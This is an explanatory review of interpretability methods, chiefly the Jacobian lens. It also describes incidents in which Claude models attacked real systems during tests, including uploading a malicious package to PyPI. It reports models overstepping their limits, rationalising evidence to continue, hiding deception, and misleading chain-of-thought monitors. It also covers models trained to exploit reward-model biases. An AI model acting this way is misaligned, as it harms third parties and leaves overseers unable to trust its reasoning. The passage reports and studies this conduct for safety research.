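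### What the Jacobian lens reads out

Steering requires someone to suspect a particular concept first. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a list of words without that step. Shone and Dunlap used it to interpret the outputs of single neurons, but it was designed for the whole residual stream. Anthropic introduced it in a 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, researchers compute

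$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The derivative is the effect of a small nudge at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer, $L$, at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer, with 768 rows and columns for a model the size of GPT-2 small. To read an activation, researchers replace all the later layers with this matrix:

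$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$. It works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

Averaging across prompts mostly removes effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the second letter of a colour, and the model has identified the colour as red. On this prompt, strengthening the direction for "red" makes the model more likely to write "e". Few other prompts link "red" to "e", so that effect nearly disappears from the average, while the direction's general tendency to make the model write "red" remains.

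A readout can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". During alignment tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The ablation result supports the steering result with a related method, but ablation can also have side effects and needs the same controls.

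The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These examples are less convincing because the researchers knew what they had trained each model to do. Reading the top ten words at every layer and position gives 600,000 words for a 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model, and someone with a suspicion could easily find a few that fit it. A better test would give the readouts to auditors who don't know what the model was trained to do, and count their false accusations as well as their successes.

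*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens clearly finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the fact. Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the Anthropic paper's findings on an open-weight model and reported the results in an invited commentary.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss one that takes several words to express.

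Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some of the noise comes from the averaging itself. The J-lens weights every source position equally, although some positions have very noisy gradients. If 99 positions each contributed 1 to a matrix entry and one contributed −200, the average would be −1.01, which has the wrong sign for 99 of the 100 positions. Their revised J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard groups that give poor readouts. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out words that tend to appear spuriously.

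In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. They describe the results as preliminary.

### What a model knew when it attacked real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation.

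Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The most informative new evidence came from experiments on text rather than activations. Researchers edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 had seen, then restarted it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

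Separate copies of the model also read the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the model had been during the attack to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

Analyses of the activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. They also weakly suggested that a second model, an internal research model, had rationalised the evidence to keep going. These findings agree with the other experiments, but they would not have been enough by themselves.

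They probably couldn't have been much stronger with present methods. Finding a representation of "real" in the activations wouldn't show that the model had concluded its target was real, because a model considering both possibilities would represent both. Researchers would need a measure of the model's conclusion, already tested on similar cases with known answers. Reliably labelled examples are scarce here, as they are for deception probes.

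Anthropic also could not find a single root cause in training. In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do on a real network.

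The same uncertainty arose in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In August, the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

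The PyPI incident shows why auditors want an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, and they would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Probes, which developers already use to detect misuse, read activations instead of text, so they might catch such a case unless the activations encode the same mistaken conclusion.

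### Complete understanding or measurable results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed by the field's progress towards that goal, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, but it could not tell from better scores whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from practical tasks, where the results were often negative.

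Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought or training a probe. The task can still test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model behaves deceptively could predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it. The team acknowledges that a task can also mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

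*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science. Lindsey emphasises a growing need for interpretability, whereas Google DeepMind emphasised slow progress. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People investigating incidents also increasingly need to know what drove a model's decisions.

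The best argument for still seeking complete understanding is that partial methods are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Steering revealed misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the original tests had missed. If the rate of misaligned behavior had stayed at 0% under steering, the model might have been well behaved, or the steering vector might have failed to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. A full account of the mechanism could distinguish these possibilities.

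Supporters of open-ended research also object to choosing projects by their expected benefits, because scientists often can't predict what a discovery will be useful for. The J-lens supports their argument. In its paper, Anthropic used it to investigate whether language models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, and it also proved useful for studying misalignment. Google DeepMind accepts such work but recommends a time limit, typically two weeks, before looking for a task to validate it. It regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't rule out success, but wants to judge it by its practical results, like other research.

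Goodfire remains more optimistic because of its results on neurons. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata thinks, superposition and the approximation errors of SAEs, two of the obstacles that Google DeepMind lists, would matter less. Self-repair would still complicate causal experiments, as would the length of the behaviour that auditors now need to explain. An attribution graph covers one output token, whereas each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the model repeatedly acted on its own earlier text and the results of its actions.
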